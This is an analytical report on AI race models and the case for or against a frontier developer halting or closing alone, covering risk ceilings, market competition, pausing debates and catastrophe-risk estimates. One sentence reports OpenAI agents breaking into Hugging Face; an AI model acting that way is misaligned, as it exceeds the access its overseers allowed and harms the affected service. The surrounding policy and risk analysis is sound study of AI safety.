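Gan also runs a version in which a full-speed takeoff takes 36 months. Racing carries an 87 percent risk in this version, and the best unilateral halt, starting at month 14.8, lowers it to 49 percent. The follower's catch-up time still limits the halt to about twelve months, so it covers a third of the full-speed takeoff instead of two thirds. Gan treats this as a slow case, but it is plausible. The AI Futures Project's published forecasts for the same stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

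### Why the closure assumption decides the answer

Under first-arrival closure, the follower causes only 13 of the 80 points of risk in the race, because the leader finishes first and ends the danger from the follower while the follower's systems are still relatively weak. A halt that makes the leader's own systems safer removes most of the total risk.

Independent closure removes that rescue. After the leader finishes, the follower continues through the most capable and most dangerous levels. It reaches them quickly because it can copy the leader's finished frontier, but its safety knowledge has grown at only half the leader's usual rate. The leader's halt does not make the follower's systems safer. The total risk falls from 99 to 94 percent, which raises the chance of survival from about 1 in 100 to 6 in 100, but the policy is still far from safe.

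The ranking of the policies also depends on the type of closure. The safety halt is the best policy in the table under first-arrival closure, but under independent closure the best is the one in which the leader spends only 0.85 percent of its compute on capability research and takes almost four years to finish. A slow leader gives the follower less to copy, so the follower reaches the dangerous levels later and has more safety knowledge when it gets there.

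A winner with a vastly superior system might manage the defensive intervention that first-arrival closure requires, but it would have to be both able and willing to act against another great power's most closely guarded project. Independent closure goes too far in the other direction by assuming the winner can do nothing to make the follower safer. Reality could easily fall between these two assumptions, and the model gives 29 percent at one end and 94 percent at the other.

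Sharing safety research would narrow that range. When Gan reruns the independent-closure case with a follower that adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after the leader's halt falls from 94 to 47 percent. If the follower adopts none of that progress, but its own safety research becomes as productive as the leader's, the risk is 62 percent.

Adoption reduces the risk much less if the leader doesn't halt. When both countries race at full speed and the follower adopts half of the leader's findings, the risk falls only from 99 to 94 percent, because a racing leader produces too little safety knowledge to share. Halting lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points without adoption and 47 with it. A leader that expects the follower's programme to stay dangerous has a strong reason to publish what it learns, though Gan doesn't model whether a rival would trust the findings or accept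 the burden of using them.

### Why a risk ceiling on the leader can backfire

Gan's ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe per month. A leader that reaches it slows down just enough to stay below it and moves the freed compute to safety research. When a follower is racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, even though it seems more sensible than a fixed halt because it restricts the leader only when its systems are dangerous. Without a follower, it lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent.

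The delay is a problem because it comes only in the last and most dangerous part of the takeoff period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month. The leader's full-speed hazard starts at 0.0047 a month, reaches the ceiling only in month 13, and would then climb to 1.20. While the leader waits, the follower closes the gap through diffusion, and both countries then spend months with highly capable systems. The follower has no ceiling, and its contribution to global risk rises from 13 to 47 points.

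A rule that makes the leader's researchers use older models has the same defect, lowering the leader's own risk to 68 percent but raising the global risk to 87 percent. The twelve-month halt avoids this because it comes at the start, when the leader's systems are still fairly safe and the follower has nothing very dangerous to copy.

The result depends on a follower that copies quickly, neglects safety and ignores the leader's example, so it doesn't show that every ceiling is harmful. With such a follower, a regulator that judges a ceiling by domestic risk alone would choose a policy that makes a global catastrophe more likely.

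### A switch-off is a different policy

The modelled halt stops capability research but leaves existing systems running. In the safety version, customers still receive 45 percent of the leader's compute. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that people who hear "slow down AI" often picture something more drastic, such as shutting down ChatGPT.

Gan doesn't model switching off the leader's existing models, but his equations allow a rough calculation. At the start of the takeoff period, those models have a state hazard of 0.00235 a month. Over a twelve-month safety halt, the hazard adds up to about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research could continue without the models, switching them off for the year would lower the global risk from 29 to about 28 percent.

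The leader's learning probably couldn't continue in full during the halt. Researchers study models by running them, and Gan counts what a lab learns from deployed models as part of the learning that needs no dedicated compute. If the leader learned nothing from deployed models for the year, global risk would be about 38 percent. If it learned nothing from any source and then resumed at full speed, global risk would be about 88 percent, compared with 80 percent if it had never stopped. The risk would be higher because the leader would resume with four times the compute and move quickly through the dangerous levels without the extra knowledge that made the halt worthwhile.

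Switching off existing models matters much more if the halt comes late. By month 15 of a full-speed takeoff, those models carry a state hazard of about 0.05 a month. Leaving them running through a twelve-month safety halt would create about a 22 percent chance of catastrophe from those models alone. A halt that late needs to restrict the use of existing systems as well as the training of new ones.

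The leader might also stop for good, as it would if its developers closed. If it does so at the start, the follower catches up after 12 months. The follower then has nobody left to copy, so it relies on its own research and completes the takeoff period around month 48. Under Gan's equations, the risk is about 62 percent if the leader's systems are off, or about 64 percent if they stay in service without any dedicated safety research.

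Either figure is the same under both closure assumptions, because only one country ever finishes, and it is lower than the risk from racing in both cases. Under first-arrival closure, it is much higher than the 29 percent risk from halting for a year and restarting, because a leader that restarts can end the danger from the follower by finishing first. Under independent closure, it is much lower than the 94 percent risk from halting for a year and restarting, because restarting gives the follower a more capable system to copy.

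The benefit of stopping for good also depends on the follower being weak without the leader. One counterexample is a follower that has the leader's compute, copies nothing and still learns about safety at half speed. Under first-arrival closure, the same calculation gives a risk of about 88 percent if both race and 91 percent if the leader stops for good. Under independent closure, stopping lowers the risk from about 98 to 91 percent. A permanent unilateral stop therefore does little good against a strong follower and can do slight harm, even though the follower in the model does not speed up in response.

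### How productive safety research is

All of these results depend on how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The AI Futures Project also judged that outside assessment of each company's risk, combined with a government limit, would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan infers the 8.3 percent from this judgment by treating that regime as a twelve-month pause at the start, with no growth in compute. The figure therefore rests on a judgment and could be much too high or too low.

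*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* varies it in a model with one lab and no rival. The table shows how many percentage points a twelve-month halt takes off a starting risk of 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research | Freed compute to safety | All compute to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the fitted value | 65.5 | 16.7 |
| Fitted value | 54.8 | 12.3 |
| Half | 35.0 | 8.2 |
| A quarter | 20.8 | 6.4 |
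| Almost zero | 4.9 | 3.6 |

In the last row, the halt slightly reduces risk even though it teaches nothing. Compute keeps growing while the lab waits, so the lab later spends fewer months at each dangerous level, and it loses no learning by moving faster. This benefit could disappear if sudden jumps are more dangerous than gradual ones. It also requires an early halt. When research achieves nothing, a halt that starts in month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points.

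Gan gives a simple test for whether another month of waiting is worthwhile:

value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of the models held in place. The test assumes that the lab later resumes the same path at the same pace.

At the start, A is 1.386 and w is 0.00235, so waiting lowers the risk if m is above 0.0017. Gan's value for a safety halt is 0.186, more than a hundred times as large. By month 15, less hazard lies ahead and the existing models are more dangerous, so m has to exceed about 0.049, roughly a quarter of Gan's value. After month 16.7 even Gan's value is too low, so a late halt may not help at all. An early halt helps even if safety research is very unproductive, but how much it helps depends heavily on how productive the research is.

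If half of the safety knowledge becomes useless by the end of the takeoff period because later models work differently, the reduction in risk shrinks from 54.8 to 41.9 points. If a fifth of the compute spent on safety also advances capability, the reduction shrinks to 48.7 points. The second problem seems likely in practice, since work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too.

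The lab's risk also depends on what it does after the halt. In Gan's most protective policy, the lab spends the whole year on safety with all of its compute, then follows its normal full-speed path one year late. Because compute has grown, that path takes only an eighth of the total, and the rest can go to safety research. The lab's own risk falls to 2 percent at the fitted productivity, compared with about 20 percent after a safety halt that ends in a sprint. However, customers get nothing for 30 months, which no company facing competitors would accept voluntarily.

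Even that policy fails if safety research is too unproductive. To keep the most capable model's hazard below the ceiling of 0.0492 a month, the lab has to halve it about 5.8 times. With all compute on safety and the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs about 17 months. It has 30 months, from an 18-month takeoff plus 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the lab can't stay under the ceiling within the permitted delay, however it divides its compute.

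## Market models: how rival companies respond when one holds back or closes

In the two-country model, the follower keeps to its plans when the leader stops, but companies that sell to the same customers would probably change theirs. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three identical labs that go through the same takeoff period and each choose their speed. Every lab uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research, picks a constant share for capability research and serves customers with the rest.

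In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out all of them. Otherwise, each lab keeps the value of its ordinary business, B, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times B. A lab that finishes a year before two rivals that finish at the same time has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third when all three finish together.

### The hurdle for one more month

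In Gan's baseline, each month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, because the extra safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure to state hazard. A lab will delay another month only if doing so lowers the cumulative hazard by at least a minimum amount, called the hurdle.

Suppose one lab finishes a month earlier. It receives its money sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent at Gan's discount rate, and its better odds of winning the prize are worth another 2.5 percent. The lab counts only its own third of the loss from a catastrophe, so it will accept a month of delay only if the reduction in hazard is at least three times what it gives up:

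racing hurdle = 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25% a month

Gan rounds this to 8.3 percent. For N labs, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A common rule slows all the labs together, so no lab's odds change, and it counts every lab's losses. The hurdle then falls to the discount rate, 0.25 percent. A lab acting alone would reject a month's delay that cut the cumulative hazard by 0.08, while the three together would accept one that cut it by 0.003.

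In the model, racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, complete the takeoff in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximizes the labs' joint profits cuts the research share to 0.06 percent, which lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent. If the rule can delay completion by at most 12 months, the best share is 7.7 percent and the risk is 47 percent.

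Gan fits the 8.3 percent hurdle rather than measuring it. He assumes that labs race at a research share of 50 percent, calculates what a month of delay is worth at that speed, and sets the prize contest strong enough to explain why they don't delay. Without the contest, the hurdle would be 0.75 percent. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the fitted hurdle drops to 1.7 percent, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule.

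### One lab's restraint

Gan then fixes one lab's research share at a lower level and lets the other two respond. The last column compares the resulting fall in risk with the fall when all three labs adopt the same share.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
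| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In every case, one lab out of three acting alone reduces risk by slightly less than a third as much as the common rule does. An 18-point fall in risk, from 75 to 57 percent, is still large for one company's decision.

How much that company loses depends heavily on how far it cuts back. Under Gan's payoff formula, a lab that cuts its research share from 50 to 10 percent loses less than 2 percent of its expected payoff, because the lower risk of catastrophe makes up for nearly all of the lost chance at the prize. A lab that cuts its share to 0.06 percent loses about a fifth. Its two rivals more than double their expected payoffs, since they face less danger and one fewer serious competitor. If all three labs adopted the 0.06 percent share, each would more than triple its payoff. These figures exclude customer revenue during the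 takeoff period, so they can't be used to estimate how much a real company would lose by holding back.

A voluntary pledge by all three labs to adopt the 0.06 percent share wouldn't hold. At that pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent, far below each lab's hurdle, so any lab could gain by speeding up again.

Market competition also weakens the case for sharing safety research, which greatly reduced the risk in the two-country model. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive for every lab, the risk at the old speed falls from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, which brings the risk back up to 66 percent. Most of the benefit remains, but a halted lab that publishes its safety findings should expect its rivals to use some of the extra safety to go faster.

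### When rivals slow down and when they speed up

When one lab slows down, its rivals become more likely to win the race. This gives them a reason to hurry, because a month's head start matters most when the odds are close to even. But a better chance of winning also means they have less to gain from speeding up and would lose more in a catastrophe.

Gan finds that when one of N identical labs eases off slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times B, the value of the rest of each company's business, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold rises to 3B with three labs, 8B with four and 15B with five. A lab that eases off slightly in a crowded market may therefore cause its rivals to speed up, unless the prize is very large compared with B.

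Gan's baseline, with three labs and a prize of three times B, is exactly on the boundary. A small act of restraint by one lab has no effect on the other two, but a large one slows them down. If one lab drops to a 0.06 percent research share, its rivals' chances of the prize rise from a third to almost half. By Gan's formulas, their hurdle then falls from 8.3 to about 7.6 percent, which lowers their research share to 35 percent.

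Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about how rivals respond. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. The commitment has to be believable, because rivals have much less reason to slow down if the firm could quietly return to full speed.

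The same researchers find a critical number of firms above which companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. As in Tan's suicide region, a company that stays out is still exposed to a rival's catastrophe, but here the number of competitors determines whether companies race at a loss. If the market is only slightly above the critical number, one company's exit could bring it back to a size at which AGI is worth building for the rest.

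### Holding back and leaving the market

Gan also calculates that the risk is 75 percent with three racing labs and 53 percent with two. This difference depends on how Gan divides the hazard, so it isn't simply the effect of closing one lab.

In the baseline, the industry has a fixed hazard at any given speed, and the labs share it equally, so each lab carries a third when there are three and half when there are two. If one of the three closed and the others continued at the same speed, each survivor would become 50 percent more dangerous and the total risk would stay at 75 percent. The total falls to 53 percent only because the two survivors slow down. Each now counts half of the hazard it creates and has only one rival to beat, so its hurdle drops to 5 percent and its research share to 11 percent. Gan uses this division to isolate the effect on incentives, and warns that it doesn't estimate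 how much physical danger another lab adds.

The alternative is to give each lab its own fixed hazard. Gan reports that total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case he calculates, from one lab to five. The table compares the two assumptions. Its figures for a single lab and for a fixed hazard per lab are calculated from his formulas.

| Number of labs | Research share, fixed industry hazard | Risk | Research share, fixed hazard per lab | Risk |
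|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 6% | 0.33% | 4% |
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 35% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 44% | 83% |

The totals for two labs are close, but they have different causes. With a fixed hazard per lab, closing one of three removes a third of the hazard, which lowers the risk to about 60 percent even if the other two don't respond. Their slower pace lowers it by only about 4 more points. The fixed-hazard version better describes a company closing, because the closure doesn't make its rivals' systems more dangerous at the same speed.

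In Gan's model, closing also reduces risk only slightly more than holding back. A lab that closes brings the risk down to about 56 percent, while one that stays open with a 0.06 percent research share brings it down to 57 percent. The lab that stays open also keeps its business, its staff and a roughly 1 percent chance of winning the prize. Under the model, a company therefore has almost no safety reason to close unless there is doubt that it can hold itself to such a slow pace.

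In both versions, the big change comes when only one lab is left, because it has nobody to race. Armstrong and colleagues' model gave a similar result for two teams. But Gan's single lab has no foreign rivals either, so the row describes a monopoly over the whole frontier. One company's exit from today's market would fall far short of creating one.

This model also uses independent closure, so a lab's exit can only reduce total risk unless its rivals speed up. Under first-arrival closure, a careful leader's exit could raise total risk.

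Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' fragmentation result instead holds the industry's total resources fixed, so each firm has more when there are fewer firms. The danger is still lower in a concentrated market, because firms there spend a smaller share of the total on speed. This assumption is closer to a real closure in which competitors take over the chips and engineers.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make the resulting system more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, firms in a market with few players may use more resources to improve safety alongside capability.

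### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a shared hazard that generally grows as the firm gets further above the threshold.

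The risk depends only on the more capable firm's position, so a follower's halt has no direct effect. A leader's halt helps only until its rival catches up and begins to set the frontier. If the leader pauses when it is already above the threshold, its state hazard lasts until safety research catches up.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β as its rival advances. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the possible outcomes are:

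- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the two firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't.

The lower cutoff is the profit growth that two firms give up by moving together at the threshold speed instead of racing. The upper cutoff is the profit growth that a single firm gives up by slowing down while its rival does not change course. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

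Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, between the two cutoffs. A leader at the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival, slows to the threshold's speed until the rival draws level. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its expected payoff per unit of initial profits is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival instead joins it at the threshold, the formulas give a payoff of about 0.370 and no further risk.

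If the leader slows down, it loses 1.5 percent if the rival keeps racing and gains about 7 percent if the rival slows down too. On these figures, the leader should slow down if it sees a better than 17 percent chance that the rival will join. This is a trust game with fairly favorable odds, but the odds come from an invented example, and a leader far above the threshold can do better by continuing to race.

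The two economists also show how a threat can sustain pacing. Both firms agree to pace, and each threatens to race forever if the other starts racing. If the hazard is too low to make mutual racing irrational, the threat works whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. It works less well if firms can hide new models before deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing however long cheating goes unnoticed.

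A company that has closed can't make such a threat. Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse a closure, but their payoff formula covers a firm left alone. With no rival advancing, the survivor gets the full growth rate α from its own progress and prefers racing to pacing as long as λ is below (1 − g)α. At a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that can respond to each other could pace safely, but the survivor of a closure would race. In Gan's model, by contrast, a lab without competitors slows almost to a stop, because labs are rewarded for beating someone else. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a more capable product earns more even without rivals. Real companies have both motives, so it is hard to predict how cautious a survivor would be.

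The same pair's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines firms that cannot restart once they have stopped. A firm that races against a racing rival is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β), and one that has stopped while its rival races is worth 1/(r + λ + β). Stopping alone leaves the hazard of disaster, λ, unchanged because the rival keeps working. With r = 3 and the other values from the previous example, it lowers the firm's value from about 0.34 to 0.20. An irreversible stop makes sense for such a firm only if it expects the rival to stop too, and the longer the rival takes, the more the stopped firm loses.

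### What the models leave out

None of these calculations accounts for where a closed company's staff and customers go next. Gan's model also can't capture how a transfer of chips would affect a lab's pace, because its labs ignore customer revenue when they choose how fast to go. A lab with 50 percent more compute would keep the same pace, use a smaller share of its compute for research, and give the rest to customers. A real lab under pressure to win would probably use some of the extra compute to go faster.

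The closed lab's customers could change the result in either direction. If its ordinary business passed equally to its two rivals, each would have more to lose. With a fixed hazard per lab, their hurdle would fall from 7.5 to about 6.4 percent, and they would slow down further. If the customers instead increased the prize for leading, the rivals would race harder.

Labs in Gan's baseline model never learn from each other, so the model omits two opposing effects. If a leading lab left the market, its rivals would lose a source of ideas, as the follower does in the two-country model, but they would gain a burst of new ideas by hiring its researchers. Which effect is larger could depend on the researchers' employment contracts.

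The models also leave out politics. A closure might frighten a government into imposing a common rule, or remove the company best placed to argue for one. With a fixed hazard per lab, closing one of three labs lowers the risk from 75 to 56 percent, while a common rule would lower it to 6 percent. If the closure left no chance of a rule, a lab that stayed in the race would need about a 28 percent chance of securing one to reduce the risk as much as closing would. Few companies could confidently claim that much influence, but a closure might also make a rule more likely, and there is no evidence from which to estimate either effect.

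Finally, Gan's model assumes that all labs are equally careful. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents an older model of an AI race, in which some developers follow safety precautions and others skip them. It finds that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. If each lab had an independent 20 percent chance of being careless, a market of three would contain a careless lab 49 percent of the time and a market of two 36 percent. But this comparison assumes that the lab that closes is a random one. A company that closes because it fears its own product is probably one of the more careful, in which case its departure leaves every careless lab in place.

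## Strategic arguments over a careful developer stopping alone

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how the company, which develops the Claude models, was handing more and more of its AI development to AI. Taken far enough, this would lead to a system that could design its own successor. Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026), but it didn't offer to stop alone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* explains that the company thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped. According to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's position,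 a pause by a single lab would accomplish much less.

### The careful lab's replacement

The usual argument against a careful lab stopping alone has three premises: another lab will take the lead, that lab will be less careful, and the danger depends mainly on which lab is leading when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. If all three are true, stopping raises the risk.

The second premise is hard for a lab to judge in its own case. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, points out that each lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If three labs each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, and all three have a financial reason to hold that belief.

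In a 2026 LessWrong post proposing that Anthropic pause, the author doubts that differences in care between developers matter much. The author argues that if a sufficiently capable AI can solve alignment by working on it, any leading developer will use one to do so, since none wants to lose control of its own system. If alignment is extremely hard, the careful lab will fail too. This argument leaves out the cases in between, where alignment takes perhaps an extra year of work that one lab would do and another would skip. The replacement argument is strongest in those cases, and nobody knows how likely they are.

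The argument also omits that a careful lab helps its rivals by staying in the race. Competitors learn from each new frontier model, so a lab that races ahead to prevent others from building a dangerous system also lets them build one sooner.

American labs and policymakers usually argue that stopping would cede the frontier to China, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. That worry is reasonable if the whole country halts, but much less so if only one company does. If Anthropic stopped, another American lab would hold the frontier, and the country's lead would shrink only by the gap between Anthropic and that lab.

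### Who would respond to the signal

The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that proposes closing a frontier company rejects the first premise of the replacement argument, or at least the assumption that rivals would carry on as before. It argues that giving up such a valuable business would show governments that the company believed its own warnings. It would also give rivals evidence that coordination was possible, and several of them have said they would like to slow down but can't because of the competition.

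One commenter on the essay thinks only OpenAI or Anthropic could send this signal, because if a weaker company closed, people would assume it was losing money and had found a flattering excuse.

Under the more limited LessWrong proposal, Anthropic would stop improving its models' capabilities for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders check that it had done so, and invite other labs to join. As evidence, the author cites the reaction to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic at first withheld from the public. The head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office responded by calling for a German AI safety institute, which the author had not thought likely.

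Mythos is a favourable comparison, though, because Anthropic could point to a specific danger. According to one reader of the proposal, financial institutions with large security budgets were telling the US Treasury that the danger was serious. A pause over a general fear of losing control would have less evidence behind it. If the company resumed after three months with little to show, people might decide that the fear had been exaggerated.

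A similar problem came up in the discussion of *Anthropic's Pause Is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* (2026), a fictional news report posted on LessWrong for April Fools' Day. In the story, Anthropic stops training new models and explains only vaguely why, yet several governments respond sympathetically. One commenter objected that the announcement has failed if it leaves everyone asking why the company stopped. A halt shows that the company is worried, but other developers need a reason to worry about their own models.

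Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, described what a competent pause might involve. Anthropic would first try every internal fix it could think of. It would then have outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute review its evidence, and show other labs that their newest models had the same problem. Its chief executive would go to Congress with a draft policy only after those steps. Another reader found this more plausible than the original story but still surprisingly optimistic.

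The signal reduces risk only if it changes what particular people do. According to the LessWrong proposal, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too". Those others include Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs, so a halt by Anthropic alone wouldn't meet that condition.

Some employees at rival labs already favor a slowdown. Axios quotes Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, comparing a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and calling for labs to coordinate a slowdown. A halt by another developer would strengthen the case such employees make to their managers, but the employees don't control their companies.

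The US government could stop every American lab, but it has strong reasons not to. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth is in those shares. If a halt crashed them, officials might regulate the industry, or they might rescue it and tell the remaining companies to hurry.

China has the least reason to respond if an American company stops. Kwa has the impression that China mostly doesn't believe in extinction risk and mainly wants relief from American export controls. A reply in the fictional report is that hardly anyone has tried to talk to China about it. Even if that is right, a company can't offer to lift export controls, so any effect on the Chinese government would probably have to come through the American government.

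So the signalling argument makes a persuasive case that stopping alone would draw attention, but a much weaker one that it would lead to action. Developers may also be able to find out whether rivals would join a pause without giving up a lead. Another commenter on the fictional report suggested a private system in which chief executives could register that they were open to discussing a pause. The system would put them in touch only if at least two had registered.

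### Influence and access to frontier models

A lab that stops loses some of its ability to reduce risk. Its researchers can no longer study the newest models, its revenue eventually falls, and governments may listen to it less. If useful safety work and political influence both depend on being at the frontier, a careful lab does more good by staying there.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that a pause would hinder alignment research, because researchers improve alignment by testing methods on real models and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would have restricted them to models no more powerful than GPT-4. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and produced mostly theory, which in her view turned out to be of little use and sometimes misleading.

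Her evidence concerns a period without capable models, whereas a lab that stops today would keep the capable models it has. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thought that same year that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing systems (Karnofsky (2023), *We're Not Ready*). The case for studying existing systems is stronger now because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face gave researchers a serious failure to study, whereas Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned. The essay on closing a company adds that a stopped lab could negotiate access to its competitors' latest models.

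Money may be a bigger obstacle than access. Kwa expected safety research at a paused Anthropic to collapse because the company could no longer afford the computing power. The fictional report's author replied that experiments on existing models probably cost much less than large training runs, and guessed that the company's products would stay competitive for 6 to 12 months at most. If that guess is right, Anthropic could afford a three-month pause but would need outside funding for its research during an indefinite one.

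The political part of the argument is harder to test. A critic of the three-month proposal says a company can pause unilaterally only once. Until it does, in his view, it can gain market share, build relationships with governments and argue for a global pause from a position of strength. He doubts that anyone would feel safer today if Anthropic had stopped six months earlier.

But a company can always find a reason to wait a little longer. The essay on closure therefore argues that companies should say under what conditions they would shut down, how anyone would know those conditions had been met, and why anyone should trust them to follow through. Without these answers, it is hard to tell a company that is saving its influence for the right moment from one that will never use it.

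### Saving the lead for later

A country that leads in AI has time to spend on safety without being overtaken. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that this time will matter most when AI approaches and then surpasses human ability. If the United States stops earlier without an international agreement, China closes part of the gap, and both countries enter the most dangerous period with less time for alignment. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the 2023 debate over pausing, calls this "burning timeline in a race".

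The commenter supports international agreements to halt. He compares an American halt without such an agreement to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China keep theirs. He also warns campaigners against intermediate goals that make a global agreement only slightly more likely but leave the world much worse off if it fails.

Another participant replied with three reasons a one-sided halt might not tighten the race. The country that continued might gain a lead so large that it had more slack than anyone before. It might feel less pressure and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in its chips. The commenter thought the first two were possible but unlikely. He saw some truth in the third, but expected the gap to close anyway and most of the slowing to come early, when it matters less.

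Gan's two-country model supports both sides on the third point. In the model, the follower slows down when it has less to copy, but it still catches up.

### Partial pauses, then and now

Belrose and Karnofsky both worried in 2023 about halts that cover only some countries or some parts of AI development. Belrose expected a pause in Western countries to push research into illegal labs and into countries with looser rules. The researchers who joined those labs would be the least safety-conscious, and they might not have to move because they could work remotely. As the countries outside the pause caught up, the paused countries would face a deadline for ending it, which would make a gradual restart difficult.

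She also expected chips to keep improving. If their performance for a given price doubled every two and a half years, a ten-year pause would end with hardware 16 times better and a twenty-year pause with hardware 256 times better. AI capabilities could jump as soon as the pause ended. The same rate gives only a 7 percent improvement over three months and 32 percent over a year, so this is mainly an objection to long pauses. However, a company that kept buying chips during a three-month pause would restart with 41 percent more computing power, at the growth rate in Gan's model.

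Belrose argued in part that AI would improve gradually if nobody interfered, so each generation of models could help align the next. Gradual improvement is harder to assume now that Anthropic describes AI speeding up its own development and says full self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. If a sudden acceleration is likely even without a pause, the risk that a pause would cause one is a weaker reason not to pause, but a badly timed restart would also be more dangerous.

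Karnofsky would have paused the whole world if it had been up to him. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on something like the path they were then following. He was much less sure about partial pauses, because the people most concerned about risk might drop out while the least concerned raced ahead. (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

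Even so, he thought one kind of unilateral halt would probably be good. If Congress, with broad public support, banned training runs larger than those of the day's best models, the ban would signal to other countries that the threat was serious. He thought this would be good even if the ban was weakly enforced at first and had no international backing. A pause by executive order, which the next president could easily cancel, seemed bad to him. He stressed that both judgments were guesses.

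Both of his examples concern governments. For companies, he favoured responsible scaling policies, in which a developer promises to pause if its models become dangerous before it has adequate protections. He hoped that people who disagreed about pausing immediately could agree on these conditions for a later pause. That compromise looks weaker now that Anthropic has loosened its own promise.

### Whether racing serves the racer

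All of these objections assume that staying at the frontier of AI development is worthwhile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this for countries in *Against racing to AGI*, even if a country cares only about its own interests. They start with a prisoner's dilemma that represents the case for racing and change the payoffs in three steps. Each number in the table is the payoff to one country.

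| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | This country races alone | This country holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first change lowers the value of a mutual race, because alignment would remove only one of several dangers. A government could misuse an aligned system, a rival could start a war to stop the project, and people could gradually hand power to AI systems that did what each user wanted. A race leaves less time to negotiate agreements and laws that might prevent these outcomes.

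A race also makes safety research less useful. Tests that find a model dangerous achieve little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. This answers the argument that safety research needs AI capabilities to keep advancing.

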